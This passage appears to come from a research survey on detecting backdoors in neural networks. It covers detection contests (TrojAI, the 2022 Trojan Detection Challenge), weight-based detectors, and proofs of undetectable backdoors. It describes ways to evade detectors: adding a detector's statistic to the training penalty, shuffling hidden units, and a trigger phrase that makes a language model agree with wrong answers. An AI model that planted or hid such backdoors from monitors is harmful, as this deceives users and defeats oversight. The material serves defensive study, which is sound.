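On the TrojAI leaderboards, the unsorted version scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of the six rounds that Huster and colleagues entered, and it equalled or beat the best rival in three. It failed in round 13, where the test models differed from the training models. It used the same method in every round, although most competitors tailored theirs to each one.

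### The backdoor or the organisers' recipe?

A weighted sum of sorted weights does not use any description of a trigger, so it is unclear what the classifier detects. Huster and colleagues faced the same question with an even simpler feature, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a tensor's squared entries. In TrojAI's round 11, the average norms of clean and infected networks overlapped so much that a detector based on them was right half the time, no better than chance, even though infected networks might be expected to have larger norms because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. Yet a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was right 64% of the time when given each tensor's norm separately.

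Both results can hold at once. If a backdoor tended to raise the norm of one layer from 10 to 11 and lower that of another from 10 to 9, the average would stay at 10, but a detector could still use the pattern to identify the network as backdoored. But Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for why such a pattern should exist.

Detectors for the 2022 networks may well have been picking up the extra training that the organisers used to turn clean networks into infected ones. Mazeika and colleagues describe no such second round for the networks that stayed clean. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the extra training, whether or not that training had planted a backdoor. The rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge allowed entrants to use such a trace.

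This matters only if an attacker can avoid leaving the trace. If every practical way of planting a backdoor disturbs the weights in the same way, a detector can rely on that disturbance even if no one can explain it. But a detector that relies on a trace left by one organiser's choice of penalty may miss a backdoor planted by an attacker who chooses a different one.

The organisers' own research gives some evidence that the penalty did leave a trace. Mazeika, Pleskov and others wrote a companion paper on backdoors that evade detection. *论文阅读笔记——How Hard Is Trojan Detection In Dnns*, a Chinese blogger's notes on a draft of that paper, describes a side effect of penalising infected networks for differing from clean ones. The parameters of different infected networks shifted in a coordinated way, and logistic regression on summary statistics then easily found the backdoors. To counter this,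 the draft added another penalty that pushed each network's statistics in its own random direction.

Infected networks are much easier to detect when infection shifts their statistics in a coordinated way. Suppose a detector uses 40 independent statistics, and infection shifts each of them by 0.3 standard deviations. Each statistic alone has an AUROC of only 0.58. If the shifts go the same way in every infected network, the best weighted sum of all 40 has an AUROC of 0.91. But if each network shifts in its own random direction, the shifts cancel out across networks and no weighted sum is of much use.

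The contest's networks probably had no such protection. Mazeika and colleagues left the random-direction penalty out of their baseline for the evasion track, and they mention only the similarity and specificity penalties when they describe the detection networks. Exness's summary statistics were well suited to detecting a coordinated shift. According to the same notes, one reviewer of the draft objected that ordinary backdoors evaded the parameter-based detector better than the supposedly evasive ones did. If the reviewer was right, the disguise made the networks easier to detect. However, the notes are a second-hand account of an early draft, so they are limited evidence.

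The CIFAR-100 row in the table supports the same interpretation. The networks were trained from random starting points, and each backdoored one had its own trigger and target, so a weight at a given position did not have the same function in every network. Yet a classifier using unsorted weights separated backdoored networks from clean ones perfectly. A shift across a whole layer would explain this more easily than 125 separate circuits, one for each trigger.

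There is also good evidence that backdoors leave traces of their own. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and this time they trained both clean and infected networks from scratch. With sorting, the detector needed only 20 training models to exceed an AUROC of 0.95, and it still worked fairly well on a trigger that was missing from its training set. None of these networks had a second round of training, so that cannot explain the result. It also cannot easily explain the results in TrojAI's image and text rounds, where the organisers fine-tuned both clean and infected models from public ones.

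In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) identified the attacker's target from the final layer alone. They compared the classes within a single network and treated one that stood out as the likely target. To find it, they used Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. They report detecting every backdoor on commonly used datasets, in an evaluation of more than 700 models and six types of trigger. Their test doesn't train on labelled networks, so it can't learn an organiser's habits. There is also no reason to expect that extra training alone would make the attacker's chosen class stand out.

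However, these results concern ordinary backdoors, and the 2022 organisers had tried to suppress exactly this kind of trace. Most likely, planting a backdoor does leave a trace in the weights, and the 2022 recipe left another. It is unknown how much each trace contributed to the winning scores.

### Testing against clean models with the same training

A control group could separate the two explanations. The organisers would put some clean networks through the same second round of training as the infected ones, with the same penalties, number of steps and stamped images, but with correct labels. If a detector developed on the contest's data flagged these clean networks, it would be reacting to the training procedure. If it flagged only the infected networks, it would be reacting to the backdoor, or at least to something that comes from training on false labels.

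Nobody seems to have published this test for the 2022 winners, but several experiments from 2026 use a similar comparison on other models. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) considers a company that regularly updates an image classifier with new data, some of which an attacker may have poisoned. Its method, MIST, first fine-tunes models on clean data many times. Before and after each fine-tuning run, it runs clean images through the model and makes a histogram of the values inside each layer. The distances between the before and after histograms show how much a harmless update normally changes a model. MIST flags a new update if its distances are too far from those of the harmless updates, allowing for how the layers tend to vary together.

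Across four datasets and eight types of attack, MIST was right 95% of the time after one update. Accuracy fell to 89% when several harmless updates had already moved the model away from the original reference. Fine-tuning alone can't explain these results, since every model in the comparison had been fine-tuned. But MIST examines a network's internal activity rather than its weights, and in this scenario the attacker can tamper with the data but doesn't control the training. The 2022 organisers did control the training, and used that control to disguise the backdoored models.

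*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) comes closer to providing the missing control. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to correctly answer questions such as what the capital of Peru is, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with the user. Khilar also trained in decoy phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers. A detector would therefore fail if it only checked whether a model had learned some special opening phrase.

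The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token (a word or word fragment). These scores are almost useless on their own, because most of what they measure has nothing to do with a backdoor. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computed the same scores for a handful of clean fine-tunes and measured how many standard deviations each of the suspect's scores was above the clean models' average. In the example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two model families, the top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

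A detector that recognised only the training recipe could not identify the trigger, so the weights of these models do hold information about the backdoor itself. The same experiments also show that a difference in training can easily be mistaken for a backdoor. When the suspect models were trained differently from the reference models, a version of the statistic meant only to detect backdoors flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the statistic flagged no clean models and still flagged every backdoored one.

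A trace in the weights can reveal the trigger even if the backdoor doesn't need that trace to work. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. This suggested that an attacker could suppress the trace and keep the backdoor, and Khilar did so by adding the detection statistic to the training penalty. The method then failed on every model, with no loss in the attack's success rate or in ordinary accuracy.

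The best method in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the difference between a suspect model and its base into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, a token naming the backdoor was among the first ten. Shuffling the model's hidden units hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights, because the units no longer lined up with those of the base model. An attacker can do this without knowing the exact statistic a detector uses. Sorting the raw weights, as Huster and colleagues did for the 2022 networks, would give the same list before and after the shuffle, but it would also erase the positions a defender needs to work out what the backdoor is.

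## Does a contest between attackers and detectors show which side has the advantage?

Khilar hid backdoors from a detector by adding the detector's statistic to the training penalty. This is an *adaptive attack*, one whose designer knows the detector it has to evade. The 2022 challenge asked entrants to build adaptive attacks, then let the detection teams respond to one of them.

### The evasion track

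In the evasion track of the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants worked with small networks that classify MNIST digits. The organisers gave them 200 clean networks and 200 specifications, each consisting of a trigger and a target label. Entrants had to train one network with each specified backdoor, using any method. The server rejected a set of networks if its average attack success rate was below 97%, so entrants couldn't hide the backdoors by making them too weak to work.

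The server then ran three detectors on the 200 infected networks and on 200 clean ones that entrants had not seen. One used the networks' accuracy, another was the organisers' specificity test, which used random triggers, and the third was MNTD. An entry's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and the lowest score won. Taking the highest makes sense because a defender can run several detectors and needs only one to work.

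Mazeika and colleagues had the server retrain MNTD for every entry. The server split the networks into five parts, trained MNTD on four of them (160 infected networks and 160 clean ones), and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. MNTD was therefore trained on labelled examples of the same attack it had to detect.

The attackers had an advantage too, since they knew all three detectors. According to the page for the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022), they could submit five trial entries a day for three months before the week that decided the results. The organisers also gave them the code for MNTD, so they could test their networks against it on their own computers as often as they wanted.

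| Attack | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard backdoors | 94.1% |
| Organisers' evasive backdoors | 73.9% |
| HRI (third place) | 54.2% |
| NJUST (second place) | 52.6% |
| Di Tang (first place) | 49.3% |

At least one detector did very well against standard backdoors, but none beat chance against the winning entry. The order of the top teams means little, because with 200 networks of each kind, luck typically moves an AUROC by about three points. The result for MNTD surprised the organisers most because, as far as they knew, no attack had ever completely evaded it after it had been trained on that attack.

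All three detectors judged a network only by its outputs, so an entrant could win this track even if the backdoor left obvious traces in the network's weights.

### Scores below 50%

An attacker can do no better than reduce a detector's AUROC to 50%, which is chance. Below 50%, the backdoor becomes easier to detect again, because a defender can reverse the sign of every score. If the AUROC is 30%, for example, the clean network gets a higher suspicion score than the infected one in 70% of pairs, so reversing the scores raises the AUROC to 70%.

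The specificity test treats a network as suspicious if random triggers push its average prediction towards one label. An attacker trying to evade the test could overcompensate and train infected networks whose predictions are spread more evenly than those of clean ones. The test would then rate the infected networks as less suspicious than the clean ones, but anyone who noticed the unusual evenness could use it to identify them.

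The organisers had not foreseen this, and their scoring rule encouraged it. Take two invented entries:

| | MNTD | Accuracy test | Specificity test | Official score | Score if the defender may reverse a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 50% | 45% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Entry B | 50% | 51% | 49% | 51% | 51% |

Entry A beats entry B under the contest's rule, although A's networks are much easier to detect. Aiming for exactly 50% was also risky, because chance could raise the result to 53%, whereas aiming well below 50% carried no penalty. Scoring each detector by its distance from 50% in either direction would have removed the incentive. The flaw mainly affected the two fixed tests. MNTD learns the direction of the difference from labelled examples, so an attacker can't gain by reversing it.

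Mazeika and colleagues report that all the winning entries still did better than the organisers' own evasive attack after allowing for this problem, but they give no corrected scores. With reversal allowed, the winner's 49.3% becomes at least 50.7%, and the real figure presumably lies between that and 73.9%. The score therefore did fall from 94.1%, but the track did not establish that the winning backdoors were undetectable even by the three detectors it used.

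### The final round

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new MNIST networks, half of them infected with one of the leading attacks. They had planned to use the first-place attack, so they ruled in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* that its designers could not win a final-round prize for detecting it. They instead used NJUST's attack, which had come second. Mazeika and colleagues do not explain the change.

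The table compares AUROCs in the final round with those in the earlier detection track. The comparison is rough because the detection track also included three other image collections.

| Detector | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| Exness | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| Indiana University Bloomington | – | 100.00% |
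| Di Tang | – | 100.00% |

The older detectors did badly. NJUST's attack evaded Neural Cleanse and ABS although the evasion server had never run either of them, so it did more than exploit quirks of the three detectors that decided its score.

The new detectors made few errors. Exness put about 750 of the 250,000 infected-clean pairs in the wrong order, compared with roughly 99,000 for Neural Cleanse. The Indiana team's detector read the parameters directly, which no detector on the evasion server had done. This is probably an important reason for the new detectors' success, since an attacker whose score depends only on outputs has little reason to disguise the weights.

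Di Tang came first in both evasion, which required hiding backdoors from the old detectors, and the final round, which required finding backdoors that someone else had hidden.

### Whether the finalists had labelled examples

The organisers gave finalists no labelled examples of NJUST's attack, which makes a score of 100% much more impressive. In *Final Round Dataset* (2022), a notice on the contest's forum announcing the networks, Mazeika wrote that there was no training set, because the organisers wanted to test detectors that teams had already developed and to see how they coped with a change of attack. The record for the dataset itself, *Final Round Dataset* (2022), is consistent with this, since it lists a single file of 851 megabytes. The Trojan Detection Challenge's rules also told finalists to use their earlier methods unmodified.

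Finalists had little time to do otherwise. Mazeika posted the notice early on 1 November, and the round closed at midnight on the night of 4 November, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) page. Each team was allowed five submissions.

The winning detectors had learned from the organisers' attack and then found backdoors planted with NJUST's method. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the detection track, that the detectors recognised only the organisers' particular penalties.

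But the finalists still knew a good deal about the networks. According to Mazeika's notice, the triggers and targets came from the same distribution as before, and the main change was the method of inserting the backdoor. The same organisers had trained the networks, which were of a familiar kind. If NJUST's method also started with a finished clean network and trained it further, a detector that recognised the extra training would have kept working.

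The Trojan Detection Challenge's rules also let finalists learn from the 1,000 unlabelled test networks as a batch. If some statistic of the weights split these networks into two clear groups of 500, a team would only have to decide which group was infected, and with five submissions it could try both answers. Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether the winners did anything like this.

The 100% result therefore shows that, without labelled examples, several teams could detect an unfamiliar method of planting familiar backdoors in a large batch of very small networks. It is stronger evidence than the detection track's 99.98%, but it covers a narrower case.

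### Who moved last

In both rounds, the side that moved last won. Attackers in the evasion track knew which detectors they faced and had three months to defeat them. In the final round, the organisers held the attack fixed and the detection teams moved last, so NJUST had no chance to adapt its attack to the detectors that scored 100%.

The organisers concluded that new detectors can catch backdoors that evade older detectors, but the evasion track also shows that new backdoors can evade detectors that catch older backdoors. Neither result shows how the contest would have ended if it had continued. NJUST might have found a way to disguise the weights without weakening the attack, or it might have had to give up some attack success, which would have been good for defenders.

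Khilar's attack is one such reply. It was tested on small language models and against a different detector, and the reply did not reduce attack success. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams first built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret. Other teams then attacked these defences, and every defence failed at least once.

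Outside a contest, the order of moves depends on the circumstances. If a public model library scans uploads with a detector that anyone can download, attackers can test their models against it before uploading them, so they move last. If the library keeps its detector private, they have to guess whether their models will pass. The library can also rescan old models whenever a better detector appears, and attackers can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The defender can therefore always move again, but perhaps only after people have been using the model for a year.

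A contest would need several rounds to measure the balance between attackers and detectors. Attackers would see the winning detectors and respond, detection teams would respond to the new attacks, and the organisers would record how much computing and how many labelled models each side needed. Falling attack success would be evidence that attackers were at a disadvantage, and a steady rise in the resources one side needed would be evidence that this side was. The 2022 challenge was an early attempt, and it stopped after one exchange. Seventy teams submitted entries across all its tracks, so a longer contest might have found enough participants.

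### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

More rounds would still test only existing attacks and detectors, whereas a mathematical proof can cover detectors that nobody has invented yet. The best-known result of this kind comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which describes a hypothetical bank that pays a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

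The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the firm's classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. On the contest's measure, every efficient detector would have an AUROC of practically 50%.

Their first construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from a defender who can query the classifier without looking inside it. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if so, changes the output. To find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently, a defender would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that there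 are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

A defender who reads the parameters might well notice the component that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. But the defender still could not find an input that triggers it. This result doesn't apply to the 2022 detection track, where entrants had all the parameters.

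The second construction does hide from a defender who sees everything, including the training data. It applies to a special kind of network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors *g*ᵢ at random and trains only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but draws the *g*ᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that every product *g*ᵢ·*k* with a secret vector *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classification.

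Anyone who could efficiently tell the two distributions apart could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers trust that these problems are hard and have based new encryption standards on them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a one-layer network with a more common type of unit, under a different assumption.

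No equivalent proof exists for networks in which every layer undergoes ordinary training. Most networks are trained this way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these hidden backdoors would survive changes to the first layer. Using the cosine backdoor also exposes it, because subtracting an ordinary input from its triggered version reveals the key.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds a more damaging criticism, credited to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently produce better adversarial examples for the cosine network than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

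### Why the proofs and the contest results are compatible

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of network, there is an attack that defeats every efficient detector. The 100% result in the final round doesn't contradict this proof, because it shows only that one particular attack, NJUST's, could be detected.

The contest's rules also prevented entrants from recreating the conditions of the proof. The organisers chose the triggers and targets, whereas the attacker in the proof designs the key and the network together. The contest's digit networks were ordinary trained five-layer networks, and nobody has proved that an undetectable backdoor exists for networks of that kind.

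The obstacle is partly mathematical. A researcher needs an exact description of honest models to prove that a backdoored model looks like one. Such a description is easy to give for vectors drawn at random from a known distribution, but nobody has one for the weights that training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a 2026 attempt to extend the idea to modern networks, gives this as the likely reason it lacks a full proof for a defender who sees the weights.

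Two other teams avoided the obstacle in 2026 by changing what counts as an honest model. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained image classifier. They prove that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored version from a clean version with random noise added to some of its weights. The proof assumes that slightly increased variation along one hidden direction in high-dimensional data is hard to detect, and that the original classifier is confident enough for the noise not to change its answers.

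Choudhary and colleagues therefore use the classifier plus noise as their clean reference, and a defender might be able to detect the noise. They would count that as a false alarm, because a noisy model without a backdoor is harmless. This definition is fair for a theorem about backdoors, but few honest suppliers add noise to their weights, so a cautious buyer might refuse any model that seems to contain it. A defender who can obtain the original weights also has more information than the proof assumes.

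Bogdanov and colleagues instead require the first layer to consist of random numbers that training never changes. This layer compresses *n* input values into *m* values, where *m* is smaller than *n*. There can be many later layers, but they must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Under these conditions, the backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Its advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses a million input values into 100, that is 0.01, or one percentage point.

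Unlike the backdoors in the contests, this one lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the network's output, which could produce a false match in a system that compares images. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can do this efficiently without the key, unlike in the cosine network. The result covers much deeper networks than the 2022 theorem does, but not networks that train their first layer, as ordinary image classifiers do.

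In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a more general impossibility result. They show that no detector can work universally without knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations, when the detector explicitly or implicitly uses some knowledge of the attacker. Contest entrants have plenty of such knowledge. Even the 2022 finalists, who had no labelled examples of NJUST's attack, knew what kinds of trigger to expect.

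### When a defender can win

The outlook for defenders improves if they can wait until the model receives a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose this setting because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that a defender with only the model can fail. They analyse a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function *f*, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
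2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\* and differs from *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each half of the time, and has to say which it is.

The random choice in step 2 is essential because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original function that already treats that input specially, then present the ordinary version as the backdoored one. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

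If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on ε, the share of answers the backdoor may change, and on the flexibility of the functions the attacker may use. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of that type can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor may change one answer in ten million, the product of the two is 0.0001, and the defender's chance of losing is roughly of that order. If the backdoor may change one answer in 1,000, the product is 1, and the theorem guarantees the defender no better odds than a coin toss.

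The defender takes a sample of ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect function's own answers, and learns a new function from them. The sample has to be small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the backdoor affects. The defender then uses the new function to predict the answer for the suspicious input. After repeating this many times with fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be an exception to an otherwise regular function, and a newly learned function will probably not reproduce it.

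Real defenders have limited computing power, but Christiano and colleagues prove that such defenders can still win efficiently whenever the functions are efficiently learnable from examples. These defenders can't win in general if the attacker may use any logical circuit of reasonable size, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that the altered answer looks like any other part of it. The proof of this second result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling that is possible under well-studied assumptions but far too slow to use in practice.

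Some defences don't need learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to count the yes-or-no checks on the path to an answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a long series of checks, so an unusually long path is a warning sign. In this small example, the defender benefits from the model's structure, as contest entrants did when they examined the weights. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether similar shortcuts exist for more complicated functions.

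These results are hard to compare with the contest scores because the game gives the defender a possible trigger, whereas entrants in the detection track never saw one. A perfect contest score therefore does not show that a defender would win the game, and a theorem about the game does not predict contest scores. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) also notes that the attacker in the game has no influence over the trigger. Most real attackers would choose their own. The 2022 evasion track was closer to the game in this respect, because the organisers generated triggers at random and gave them to entrants.

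An attacker who plants a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples can make less use of cryptography. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that follow a secret rule, so that the attacker can keep producing new ones and a defender can't block them all one at a time. The model has to learn this rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and obtain a working copy of the rule. The attacker therefore can't choose a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either.

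Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together. With the hard rule, both stayed at chance. The proof does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, or the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, which tamper with the random numbers used in training. It also concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it requires the defender to have a supply of known triggers.

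## Do the winning detectors work on attacks they were not built for?

In the final round of the 2022 challenge, several detectors scored 100% against a new way of planting backdoors, but their developers already knew the kinds of triggers and networks involved. An attacker outside a contest can change much more. They might use a type of trigger that nobody considered, train the model in an unusual way, target a model with a different architecture or task, or plant a backdoor that works only some of the time.

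A detector *transfers* if it still works after this kind of change. Contests rarely measure transfer, because organisers usually make the training and test models by the same process. Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI's test team, which reran old entries on other models, and from researchers who tried existing detectors on their own backdoors.

### Running detectors on another round's models

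TrojAI's early rounds all used image classifiers, so a detector built for one round could run on the models from another. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors submitted in rounds 2, 3 and 4, between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from all three rounds. They compared the results by cross-entropy. To beat a round, a team had to reduce its cross-entropy to about half of what a detector would get by always answering 0.5.

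Most of the detectors did poorly on rounds they were not built for. ARM-UCSD's entries for round 3 did well on that round but badly on rounds 2 and 4. TrinitySRITrojAI's entries for round 4 did well on that round but not on rounds 2 and 3.

One team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, which included developers of K-Arm, improved from round to round. Its round 2 detectors were slightly useful on round 3 and did poorly on round 4. By round 3, several of its detectors still did well on round 2, and by round 4, some did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

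Reese and colleagues count this improvement as a success for the programme. But the team already had labelled models from rounds 2 and 3 when it built its round 4 detectors, so the improvement shows that it learned to cover more of the cases it had seen. A defender needs a detector that works on later cases, and none of the team's round 2 or round 3 detectors did well on round 4.

Cross-entropy may make the transfer look worse than it was, because it also penalises poor calibration. Developers could fix poor calibration with a few labelled examples, but they would have to rebuild a detector that no longer ranks infected models above clean ones. The comparison used only cross-entropy, so it cannot show which of these problems lowered the detectors' performance.

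Reese and colleagues also checked for overfitting within round 4 by running each detector on the training models, the test models and a holdout set. Three early entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it beat the round. Teams do not seem to have used repeated submissions to learn the quirks of the test set, since scores on it were not much better than on the holdout set.

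### How little of the possible variation TrojAI could test

Many settings changed between rounds, so these comparisons do not show which change caused a detector to fail. Reese and colleagues tried to find out by studying variation within rounds. For each detector that had done well, they trained a decision tree to predict the detector's performance on a model from that model's settings. They then estimated how much each setting shifted the detector's accuracy.

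The difficulty was the number of possible models. In round 4, the settings that the researchers could control and thought relevant allowed about 900 million combinations. The analysis covered roughly 300 models, or 0.00003% of that number. Even a simple model took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a high-end graphics card, so training one model for every combination would take a single card more than 500,000 years.

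A small sample can still show the effect of each setting on its own, because the same 300 models can be used to test every setting, but it cannot show the effects of most combinations. The decision trees matched the detectors' results closely, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 95% in round 4. They may be less reliable than this score suggests, because the researchers did not limit the trees' size and scored them partly on the data used to train them.

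Teams usually had labelled training models with the same mix of settings as the test models. If a detector was equally accurate across image sources, for example, those sources were also in its training data, and it could still fail on a new one.

### New triggers

Huster and colleagues ran the most controlled test of a new trigger, using their 400 small networks for classifying pictures of clothing. Each infected network had either a checkerboard trigger, which changes the image little in total, or a watermark trigger, which changes no single pixel by much. They divided the networks into two groups, each with all the networks infected with one trigger and half of the clean ones. They then trained their linear weight classifier on one group and tested it on the other.

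| Network | Trigger in training | Trigger in the test | AUROC, sorted weights | AUROC, unsorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.99 | 0.47 |

With sorted weights, the classifier transferred well in three cases and fairly well in the fourth. The unsorted version did very poorly on these networks even without a change of trigger, so the new trigger does not explain its failure. The two triggers must therefore leave similar traces in the weights. However, the networks were small and all trained the same way.

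TrojAI's round 13, which opened in March 2023, was a harder test. Its models were object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. NIST, which ran the tests, reports on its *object-detection-feb2023* data page that teams had 128 training models and that the test and holdout sets had 192 models each. Huster and colleagues report that the training and test models had different triggers and came from different distributions.

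Their linear classifier scored an AUROC of 0.52 in round 13, no better than chance, and six variants of it scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The same method had reached 0.96 in round 10, which was also on object detection, so the task itself was not the problem. The classifier's cross-entropy in round 13 was 1.14, much worse than the 0.693 it would have got by always answering 0.5. It was therefore often confident and wrong, and a user could not have told from its probabilities that it had stopped working.

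One rival entry used a form of trigger inversion and reached an AUROC of 0.93. Huster and colleagues write that no other technique got above 0.8. In the analysis by Reese and colleagues, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers was the only team to pass the usual threshold for good detectors, and its ten best entries averaged 0.90. The nearest entries from two other teams averaged 0.76 and 0.72. Those two teams had particular trouble with small polygon triggers.

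Trigger inversion has an advantage on attacks it was not built for because it searches for a trigger in the suspect model itself. It needs labelled models mainly to decide how small or effective a trigger must be to count as suspicious. A weight classifier learns what a backdoor looks like from the labelled models, so it depends much more on the test models resembling them.

The new triggers may not have been the only reason round 13 was hard. Majurski (2023) pointed out in his announcement of the round, *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, that the models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Huster and colleagues think that parameters the main task does not need may help to hide a backdoor, which would make a weight classifier less accurate even if the triggers stayed the same. Testing the classifier on held-out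 training models would help to separate these explanations. A high score would mean that the difficulty came from the difference between the training and test sets, and a low score would mean that the backdoors were hard to detect from the weights.

### Triggers that a good average can hide

Detectors can also miss a type of trigger even when the training and test models come from the same process. In TrojAI's round 9, on text models, Reese and colleagues selected 25 detectors with an average AUROC of 0.88. These detectors caught only about 32% of the models infected with one kind of phrase trigger, used in models that pick out names in a text. On the rest of the models, clean and infected, their accuracy was 86%.

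Models with this trigger made up only 4% of the evaluations, so missing most of them barely affected the average. An attacker who knew about the weakness could use that trigger every time. In round 11, on images, detectors were good at detecting filters that change the whole picture, but their accuracy was more than 20% lower on infected models without such a filter.

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) explains why a detector's success often depends on the type of trigger. Trigger inversion has to assume how the trigger is combined with the image, such as by pasting a patch over part of the image or adding a faint pattern to every pixel. If the attacker used a different method, the search may look for the wrong kind of trigger. A meta-network trained on a pool of infected models may not recognise a trigger type that was missing from the pool.

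Their own method, MM-BD, does not need a model of the trigger. For each class, it starts from random images and searches for the input that gives that class the largest possible lead over all the others. A backdoor tends to make this lead unusually large for the attacker's target class, whatever the trigger looks like, so the method flags a network if one class has an unusually large lead. It does not need clean images or other networks for comparison, but it relies on the backdoor having a high enough attack success rate.

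### A contest with unknown attack types

The Rayan AI Contest tested this kind of general detector. In *Winning Solutions for the Rayan AI Contest*, Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) describe its backdoor task, in which their team came second. The organisers trained image classifiers on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and planted backdoors using different methods. Some triggers varied from one image to the next, and some attacks left the labels of the poisoned training images correct, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. Detectors had to classify each network as clean or backdoored from its parameters and 1% of the clean training data, without information about the type of attack.

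The winning team classified 79% of the networks correctly, the runner-up 78%, and the tenth-place team 65%. Nafisi and colleagues built their detector on MM-BD. In its original form, MM-BD reached only about 60%, so dropping the assumption about the trigger was evidently not enough for high accuracy.

Their main change was to adjust values inside the network instead of an input image. They ran clean images through the first few layers, then adjusted the resulting values to make the network as confident as possible in each class. If one class reached a much higher confidence than expected from the other classes' scores, the detector flagged the network.

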